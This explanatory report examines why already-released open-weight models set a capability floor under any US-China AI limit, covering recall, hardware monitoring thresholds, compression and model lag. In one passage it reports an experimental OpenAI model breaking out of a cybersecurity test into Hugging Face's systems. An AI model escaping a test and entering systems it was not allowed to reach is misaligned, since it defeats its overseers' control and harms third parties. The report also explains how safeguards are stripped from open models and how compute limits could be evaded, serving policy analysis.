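# Released open-weight models as the capability floor under any international AI limit

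## What are open weights, and what limits on AI are being proposed?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Chinese companies make most of the capable ones. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI, as people in politics and the technology industry called for stricter rules. The two governments have not agreed on any limit to how capable AI may become. If they ever do, the capabilities of the open-weight models already released will determine how low they can set it.

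The reasoning has three steps. Nobody can withdraw weights after publication, because copies sit on machines that the developer does not control. A limit binds only what people train, release or run after it takes effect. The limit therefore starts from the level that published models have already reached. (A state could forbid its citizens to run an old model as well as a new one, but it would then have to find the people who run it, and the files are already on private disks.)

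The capability floor is the highest capability available from weights already published, and no later limit can push what is available below it. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, including unreleased models, though most measurements can cover only released ones. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on hacking skills at four to seven months. The protected range is the capability above the floor that a limit can still keep from becoming freely available.

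### How developers make and run a model

The weights of a model are a long list of numbers that a computer combines with the user's text to produce an answer. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta published in July 2024, is old by now but still a good example because Meta disclosed how it built the model. Its 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training sets these numbers. Meta's computers had the model predict each next fragment in more than 15 trillion fragments of text, and adjusted the weights slightly after each batch to reduce its errors.

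Engineers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A single multiplication of two decimal numbers is one FLOP. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chip it used, Nvidia's H100, performs at best about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so one chip would have needed 3.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or roughly 1,200 years. Meta used some 16,000 chips, which would have finished in about four weeks at full speed, though real clusters run well below that. People who want to limit AI often propose limits in FLOP because a training run that occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks is hard to hide.

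Inference means running the finished model, as ChatGPT does each time someone sends it a question. For a model built like Llama 3.1 405B, each fragment of the answer takes about two FLOP per weight. An answer of 500 fragments therefore takes around 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about a hundred-billionth of the computation used to train the model. People who download a trained model pay only for inference.

After the first long training run, developers usually train the model further, which is called post-training and usually costs far less than starting from scratch. The Chinese company DeepSeek post-trained its base model, V3, to work through problems step by step and published the result as R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek said this post-training cost $294,000, compared with roughly $6 million for the base model. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can also post-train it without asking the original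 developer.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated by R1 to train a family of much smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion weights. Developers can also distill a closed model by collecting its answers through the ordinary paid service, usually against the owner's wishes. Hedlin suggests making the practice legitimate by having the leading closed laboratories sell distillation rights to American developers of open models.

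### Open and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service it controls. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, run their strongest models this way. They can refuse a request, cut off a customer or tighten a safeguard overnight. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these controls on release, and users can often easily remove the safeguards.

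In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked the analysis of some of the malicious code. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The lack of restrictions that helped the defenders would help an attacker just as well.

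People often call such models "open source". Hall considers the phrase imprecise, since the developers do not usually publish the training data or the code. This hardly matters for a limit on AI, because anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

Hedlin names four models among the capable open-weight ones of autumn 2026, all of them Chinese:

| Model | Maker |
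|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, formerly Zhipu |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba |

American companies publish weights too. Meta has an open model called Muse Glimmer, which is small enough for a personal device, and the startup Thinking Machines launched an open-weight model in July. But the Chinese models are more widely used. Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. In August 2026, seven of the ten models that handled the most text there were Chinese and open-weight.

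### Four kinds of limit

Proposals to limit AI differ mainly in what they restrict.

- A training cap bans training runs above a set amount of computation, say 10²⁵ FLOP. (The European Union's AI Act already uses that figure, though only to decide which developers owe extra safety duties.)
- A pause stops the training of more capable models for a period, or until the parties agree that some condition holds.
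- A capability threshold applies once tests show that a model can do a particular thing, such as break into a defended computer network, however little computation went into it.
- A deployment limit restricts who may release or run a model, or for what purpose.

Negotiators can combine these limits. For instance, a training cap can define which training a pause stops. But enforcing them takes different kinds of access. An inspector can check a training cap largely by counting chips and watching large data centres. Enforcing a capability threshold requires testing the model itself, preferably before its release. Enforcing a deployment limit requires knowing what users are doing. A company has that knowledge when it runs a closed model on its own servers, but nobody has it when thousands of strangers run downloaded copies.

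### Where the US-China talks stand

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). AI was among the subjects they "lightly" discussed in Beijing, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

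By July officials were preparing the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency, planned for September. *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes, listed the topics at that stage as frontier models, theft of intellectual property and "open-source risks". *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was weighing its own controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Controls on weights could range from a review before release to a ban on publication. A ban would cut off new open models from China, their main source, without a treaty.

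The subject of US-China discussions on AI seems to have narrowed as the summit approached. In mid-September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing AI's "shared risks" with China, according to the Axios article *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. They did not discuss chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

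The Washington summit a few days later adopted that proposal and little else on AI. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the governments described the dialogue differently. The White House announced that both sides would now call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

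CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. According to the Chinese readout described in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

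Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on November 10, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Besides the alert channel, he expected each side to show the other how it tests advanced models before release and how it keeps people in charge of the technology. Of these, pre-release testing is the most relevant to open weights, because a developer cannot act on a bad result after release. The two sides would share their testing methods, but neither government has undertaken to hold back a model that does badly in the tests.

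Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. According to China's state news agency, Xi asked for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump listed "super intelligence" among areas for cooperation, along with farm products and energy (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

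Back in Washington, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a deployment limit, and the closest the talks have come to a limit of any kind. The evidence for it is Bessent's statement, however, because the Chinese account of the meeting contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Neither account mentions a session of the new dialogue, which was due that month.

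The presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Open weights were on the agenda in July but had dropped out of view by September. Neither the AI passages that the two governments published after the Washington summit nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen mentions them, though officials may have raised the matter in private. Bessent did complain about the models in public after Shenzhen, telling an interviewer that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

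Hedlin, writing as the Washington summit opened, thought the question had received surprisingly little attention. In Hedlin's view, the United States would struggle to raise it because it has few leading open-weight models of its own, so any American proposal to restrict them could look like a pretext for hobbling China's AI industry. Hedlin proposed that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars to buying capable and safe American open-weight models, so that both countries would have comparable models to put under common rules. Hedlin also expected American researchers to find ways of removing dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and bioweapons skills, before release. If the removal does not hold, every stronger American release would raise the capability floor under the agreement it was supposed to make possible.

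## Can a released model be recalled or kept from use?

A government that regrets the publication of a model could try to withdraw the files or stop people from running them. Withdrawing the files is close to impossible, because copying them costs almost nothing and nobody can show that the last copy is gone. Stopping people from running them is hard but more feasible, because a large model runs well only on chips with enough memory to hold its weights, and those chips are expensive and come from a handful of factories. The capability floor therefore lasts as long as the files do, but it is higher for people who can get better hardware.

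### Why nobody can take the files back

On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, at that time the largest open-weight model. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The whole model fits on a 2-terabyte drive, a common size in home computers.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng, a sceptic about bans, as saying that published weights spread around the world within minutes. For a model as large as K3, this is true of a company with a fast connection, which could download it in about 20 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives average download speeds of 310 megabits per second in the United States and 207 in China, at which a household would need roughly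 11 and 17 hours. A government that ordered a withdrawal the day after release would still be too late to prevent copies from spreading.

Moonshot also used more than one host. Its page for the model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, links to Hugging Face, an American platform, and ModelScope, a Chinese one. Other people then post their own versions, such as *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed K3 that a third party offers on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) lists about 220,000 downloads for the most popular model in the company's older K2 family. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so the number of complete copies is smaller and unknown.

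Moonshot could delete its own uploads, but the remaining copies would work just as well, and any one of them could be used to make more. Proving a recall complete would require showing that no copy survives on any disk anywhere, and a state has no way to prove that it does not have a file.

This makes weights very different from the things arms control usually covers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, drafted a treaty for that purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The precedents they cite include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships each power had to scrap, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably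 destroyed most of them. Inspectors can watch a ship being broken up and cross it off the list, but there is no list of the copies of a released model's weights.

Unreleased models pose this problem too. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), another MIRI paper, calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Developers spread a model's weights over many chips during training and save many intermediate versions, so ordinary training already produces many copies. Tamper-proof logs would not prove deletion, because someone with access to the hardware might still extract the weights. The developer has the best access and may want to keep a copy. A state that deleted a model could therefore fail to convince its rival that it had.

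Barnett grades the ways governments could lose control of AI by how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett rates the spread of chips beyond the reach of trackers "difficult" to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible". Weights that a developer has shared with only a small group are a partial exception, since the authorities might step in before the weights spread further. They still could not verify that nobody had made another copy.

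### What the owner of a closed model can do

On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an order that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as an export control directive suspending all access by foreign nationals to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Formally, the Commerce Department had required a licence for such access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

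Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company thought this was a poor reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide by the next day, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. OpenAI had also come under pressure, with a request that it release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

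"Recall" here meant stopping a service. The weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled, so the models could return in under three weeks, and Barnett's problem of proving deletion never came up. The order kept every customer from running Fable 5 in the meantime because none of them had the weights. If Beijing had sent Moonshot the same order about K3 in August, it would have ended Moonshot's own paid service but left every downloaded copy running.

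In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Deakin University security scholar Muhammad Amir draws a different lesson from the June order. He notes that the weakness could already be reproduced in rival systems, and concludes that nobody can withdraw knowledge once it has spread. The episode is weak evidence for that, because the only rival model Anthropic named, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is also closed, and the government could have ordered OpenAI to switch it off too. Amir's conclusion holds much better for published weights.

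Control over the service also lets a developer maintain its safeguards. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can detect and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, in some cases within minutes. MacCarthy argues that this doesn't justify leaving safeguards out, because people can also strip them from closed models through distillation or further training. They can, but a company that sells further training of its closed model can see the customer's job and close the account, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do when someone trains it on a private machine. Estimates of the capability floor should therefore include what published models can do with their safeguards removed.

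### Training needs thousands of chips, running needs a few

Since the released files cannot be recalled, Barnett considers the hardware instead. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. For example, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB, which fits on 11 H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Meta used about 1,500 times as many to train it.

Big clusters are much easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably track down data centres with the computing capacity of about 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about data centres with the capacity of 1,000 chips and expect great difficulty below 100. So governments can probably find the places where frontier models are trained, but anyone who only wants to run a finished model can do so on a cluster that governments probably cannot find.

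Barnett concludes that governments should stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. If such a model already existed, governments would have to monitor every small cluster able to run it, or ensure that those clusters ran only approved models. Barnett calls this substantially harder than restricting training, and thinks it might become effectively impossible once the weights were public. The plan in *The Closing Window* would still let people run existing models, because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous.

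The draft treaty makes the same concession, even though Rahman, also at MIRI, calls it the most restrictive proposal of its kind in the literature. It says that preventing the use of weights already released "is not feasible", so it takes the capability floor as given and would try only to stop people from modifying those models heavily.

One fair objection to Barnett's comparison is that a few chips can run one copy of a model for a modest number of users at once, whereas some dangers may need thousands of copies working for weeks. Barnett acknowledges that a model that is dangerous only at very large scale may be dangerous only on large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring. Barnett worries most about small clusters if a modest amount of inference could do great harm, or could speed up AI research enough to produce a more dangerous model.

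### Which models fit on an unmonitored cluster?

The draft treaty sets exact limits on unmonitored hardware, so its effect on particular models is easy to work out. It covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the total for sixteen 80 GB H100s. A cluster at or below both limits can be kept anywhere. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is beyond nearly all private individuals but within reach of a mid-sized company, a university department or a well-funded criminal group.

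The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often train with 16 bits per weight and then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits for everyday use, which saves memory and usually reduces accuracy slightly. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion weights. DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

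| Model | Weights | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 2.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | about 310 GB |
| DeepSeek's largest | 1.6 trillion | 1,600 GB (too large) | 800 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB (too large) | 1,400 GB (too large) | 875 GB |

K2 fits on an unmonitored cluster even at 8 bits, with 280 GB to spare for the working memory needed during a conversation. K3 does not fit even at 4 bits. Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4 bits and published it at that precision, so the 4-bit version is the full model. Its files take up 1,560 GB rather than the table's 1,400 GB, because the storage format adds a shared scaling factor for each small block of weights and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Holding them would take at least 20 H100s.

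When Barnett wrote that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, the top open models took up about 1 TB. The newer K3 is too large for the 1,280 GB of memory that such a cluster could have under the draft treaty. The capability floor would therefore have two levels. Anyone using a monitored data centre could run K3, because the treaty allows inference on existing models there. Outside, people would be limited to the best model that fits on an unmonitored cluster. An individual with a gaming computer would be limited to still smaller models, because a graphics card with 24 GB of memory holds fewer than 50 billion weights at 4 bits.

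However, Moonshot's page lists a single Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips as suitable for K3. Eight of those chips have more than 2,000 GB of memory in total. The treaty would require the owner to declare that server, but one server in an ordinary rack is hard to find if the owner doesn't declare it.

### How compression and slower hardware change the answer

Someone has already compressed K3 enough to fit under the memory limit. At 2.5 bits per weight, the version on Hugging Face should need about 875 GB, which leaves about 400 GB free on a 1,280 GB cluster. Rounding the weights this coarsely normally makes a model worse. How much worse matters because the capability floor outside monitored data centres would be the compressed K3 or the best smaller model, whichever is stronger. Compression methods keep improving and work on files that people already have, so a limit that excludes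 a model today may not exclude it later. Negotiators would have to set the limit well below the size of the model they were worried about.

*Article II*, a version of the draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book by MIRI's leaders, limits only computing capacity, not memory. Older chips are slow but have a lot of memory for their speed, so a set of them can hold a large model and stay under the limit. Rahman calculates that 50 of Nvidia's A100 chips amount to 15.76 H100-equivalents, just under the limit, and have 4,000 GB of memory. They would hold K3 with more than 2,400 GB left over. At Rahman's price of $7,000 a chip, they cost $350,000. Twenty-six of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with 3,328 GB of memory, would also stay under the limit.

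Rahman's proposed 1,280 GB memory limit would close this gap, but Rahman meant it to address people training a large model across many small clusters linked by the internet. A cluster with more memory can train a larger model, so Rahman wanted to cap memory too. Keeping K3 off unmonitored hardware is a side effect. Under the limit, someone could own at most 16 A100s without monitoring, or about five H100-equivalents.

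Anyone willing to accept slower output can get around the limit by running the model from a server's ordinary memory. The limit counts only accelerator memory, and ordinary memory is cheaper, slower and available in amounts well above 1,560 GB. K3 suits this approach fairly well because it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights to produce each fragment of text. At 4 bits per weight, that means reading about 52 GB from memory per fragment, so a server that reads 500 GB a second could produce about ten fragments a second at best, or perhaps seven words.

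That is faster than most people read, but K3 always reasons at length before it answers. If it wrote 20,000 fragments of reasoning first, the user would wait more than half an hour for a reply. One person with a few hard questions could put up with that wait, but that speed would be useless for running hundreds of agents at once. So for a determined user, the memory limit affects K3's speed and scale more than whether it can run at all.

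### Removing weights from hosting platforms

The US government has so far used none of its stronger powers against a published model. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. It was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases of the models. According to MacCarthy, its voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models.

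MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the government could effectively ban a released model. MacCarthy considers a general ban on open-weight models a terrible idea, but wants the government to review them like any others and ban the ones that fail. People get weights from platforms like Hugging Face, or run them on servers that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches all of these companies. MacCarthy expects that a banned model would survive only in the places where people trade stolen credit cards, and that ordinary businesses would avoid it. To the objection that only criminals would then have it, MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material anyway.

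The argument holds for ordinary users. A bank or a hospital would drop a banned model at once, and so would most start-ups. But the comparison with guns is misleading, because someone has to make each gun and carry it across a border, whereas one copy of a file can supply everybody. Pirated films and abuse images are a better comparison because they also spread as files, and decades of enforcement have made them harder to get without eliminating them. A ban would therefore lower the capability that most people use but not the highest available capability, which defines the floor. It would help against careless commercial use but would hardly affect a skilled hacking group or a foreign intelligence service.

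MacCarthy accepts that a ban in one country would be incomplete, because foreign hosts and foreign companies lie beyond the reach of American law. He suggests cooperating with China on narrow, technical risks, as the two countries' police already do against child pornography networks and scam centres. An agreement between the two governments would close much of the gap. Washington could order Hugging Face to take a model down while Beijing did the same with ModelScope, which would remove it from both of the hosts that Moonshot links to. Copies would remain on hosts in other countries, file-sharing networks and private disks, but newcomers would have to look harder for them, and fewer would bother.

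The Chinese government would need a reason to suppress its own companies' most successful products. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model, open or closed, in the United States, and using that condition to bargain with China. Exempting open-weight models from review gives up this leverage.

### Orders to cloud providers and controls on chips

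A cloud company can easily drop a model from the ready-made ones it offers, but it is harder to stop a customer who rents bare machines from loading the weights onto them. Providers do not normally inspect what their customers run, and a compressed or slightly altered copy no longer matches the original file. Barnett mentions two ways around this. A provider could look for prohibited kinds of work, such as designing biological weapons, or verify that its chips run only models on an approved list. With an approved list, nobody has to recognise every disguised copy of a banned model, but inspectors would have to check everyone's AI workloads, including harmless ones. Barnett says the tools for monitoring chips still need to get beyond prototypes.

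Governments can also restrict who gets the chips. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, through data centres abroad. The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The United States had restricted sales of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them elsewhere, according to McQue (2026), *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. One Singapore company, Megaspeed International, is suspected of selling such access. The rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

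The rule may slow the training of the next Chinese model, and so the rise of the capability floor, but it does much less to limit who can use the models already released. The companies it targets need thousands of chips, while someone in a country the rule doesn't cover needs only about a dozen to run K2. Chinese users can also turn to Huawei's chips, which by Rahman's figures have more than enough memory.

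Stricter controls could reach small users. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering them to cloud services, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres. That would also make orders to cloud providers far more effective. Chips could also include a mechanism that proves their location or stops them from working without a regularly renewed licence. According to Rahman, chips now in use have no such mechanisms, and engineers cannot add them unless the right firmware is already there. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about adapting existing chips. They expect the mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, and think adapting the chips might then take one to two years if governments already know where the chips are.

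Informants would help less against people running models than against people training them. Rahman recommends paying whistleblowers to report secret training, because an operation spread over hundreds of sites needs a large staff, any of whom might talk. Running a downloaded model on a single cluster takes one or two people. The cluster also costs a few hundred thousand dollars, compared with the $441 million that Rahman estimates for secretly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, so financial investigators are less likely to notice the purchase.

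Released models may become harder to run over time, because the chips they need wear out even though the model files don't. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow all new AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and the stock of unmonitored hardware would shrink as old chips failed. The draft treaty puts the usual working life of an AI chip at only a few years, but the A100 suggests that the wait could be longer. Nvidia introduced it in 2020, and in 2026 Rahman found that it was still often the best choice for someone trying to escape monitoring, because it is cheap and plentiful and has so much memory.

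## How far do open models trail the best closed ones?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed models on the market. On tests whose questions developers cannot study in advance, the lag was eight to ten months. These figures exclude unreleased closed models, so open models trail the true frontier by more. The lag determines how much a treaty limit could still protect.

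### How to measure a lag

The lag can be measured as the number of days between the release of the first closed model to reach a given test score and the release of the first open-weight model to reach it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek's R1 reached the same level when its weights came out on January 20, 2025, 130 days later.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to the main open-weight releases since May 2024, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. The newest leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score at the start of September.

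After a release, the lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. By December 3 nobody had, and K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. K3.1 Pro came out 100 days after K3, so if no other open-weight model overtook K3 on this index in between, the lag grew from 95 days to 195, then fell to 64 when K3.1 Pro was released. Over those 100 days it would have averaged 145 days, or nearly five months. Someone could therefore correctly describe these two models as two, five or six months behind, depending on whether they used the lowest, average or highest lag.

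Measuring the lag by a model's announcement date makes it slightly too short, because only publishing the weights raises the capability floor. Moonshot released K3 on July 16 but published the weights eleven days later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it strengthened its safety controls.

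### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 the group found that open-weight models trailed the most capable models by three months on average, or about 7 points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026.

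Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. A gap that large is compatible with a lag of four months because closed models improve in jumps. On the day a company releases a much stronger closed model, open models fall many points behind, but the lag in time starts only when closed models pass the best open one, which may be that same day.

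A small change in a score can move the lag by months. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. The first closed model above that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, the first closed model to reach its level would have been GPT-5, from August 2025, which scored 150.0, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, is far wider than two points.

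Epoch also revises its scores, raising OpenAI's o3 from about 144 points in October 2025 to about 147 in May 2026. The increase in the average lag from three months to four is therefore too small to show that open models were falling behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

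Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half of its attempts. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as open models can.

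Mozilla found that the task length of open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Similar extrapolations have been wrong before. On June 22, 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that it would reach zero on December 3. On that day, Raschka's figure for the lag, from a related index by the same firm, was 93 days.

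Dborin also distrusted the line. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months, and much of the improvement had come in coding. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, give a reason to distrust any fixed set of tests: "Every benchmark is a product of a particular era." Once closed models approach the top score on an old test, they have little room to improve, so open models catch up on that test even if they are falling behind on harder work.

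### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has concentrated on hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how the institute used two kinds of test to reach its July estimate that open models trail by four to seven months.

In one evaluation, models attempted 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as exploiting a software flaw or breaking into a website. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with technical training but little security experience, and eight usually require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months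 older.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not been among the best closed models even seven months earlier.

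GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI considers this test weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer simulated networks to draw on.

The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 70 attempts on the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would make up for some of the lag if each had a real chance of working.

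AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed, because it had found a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat those advances.

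### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was the strongest open model on their cyber tests but performed far below the leading American models.

One of the tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not achieve it on any.

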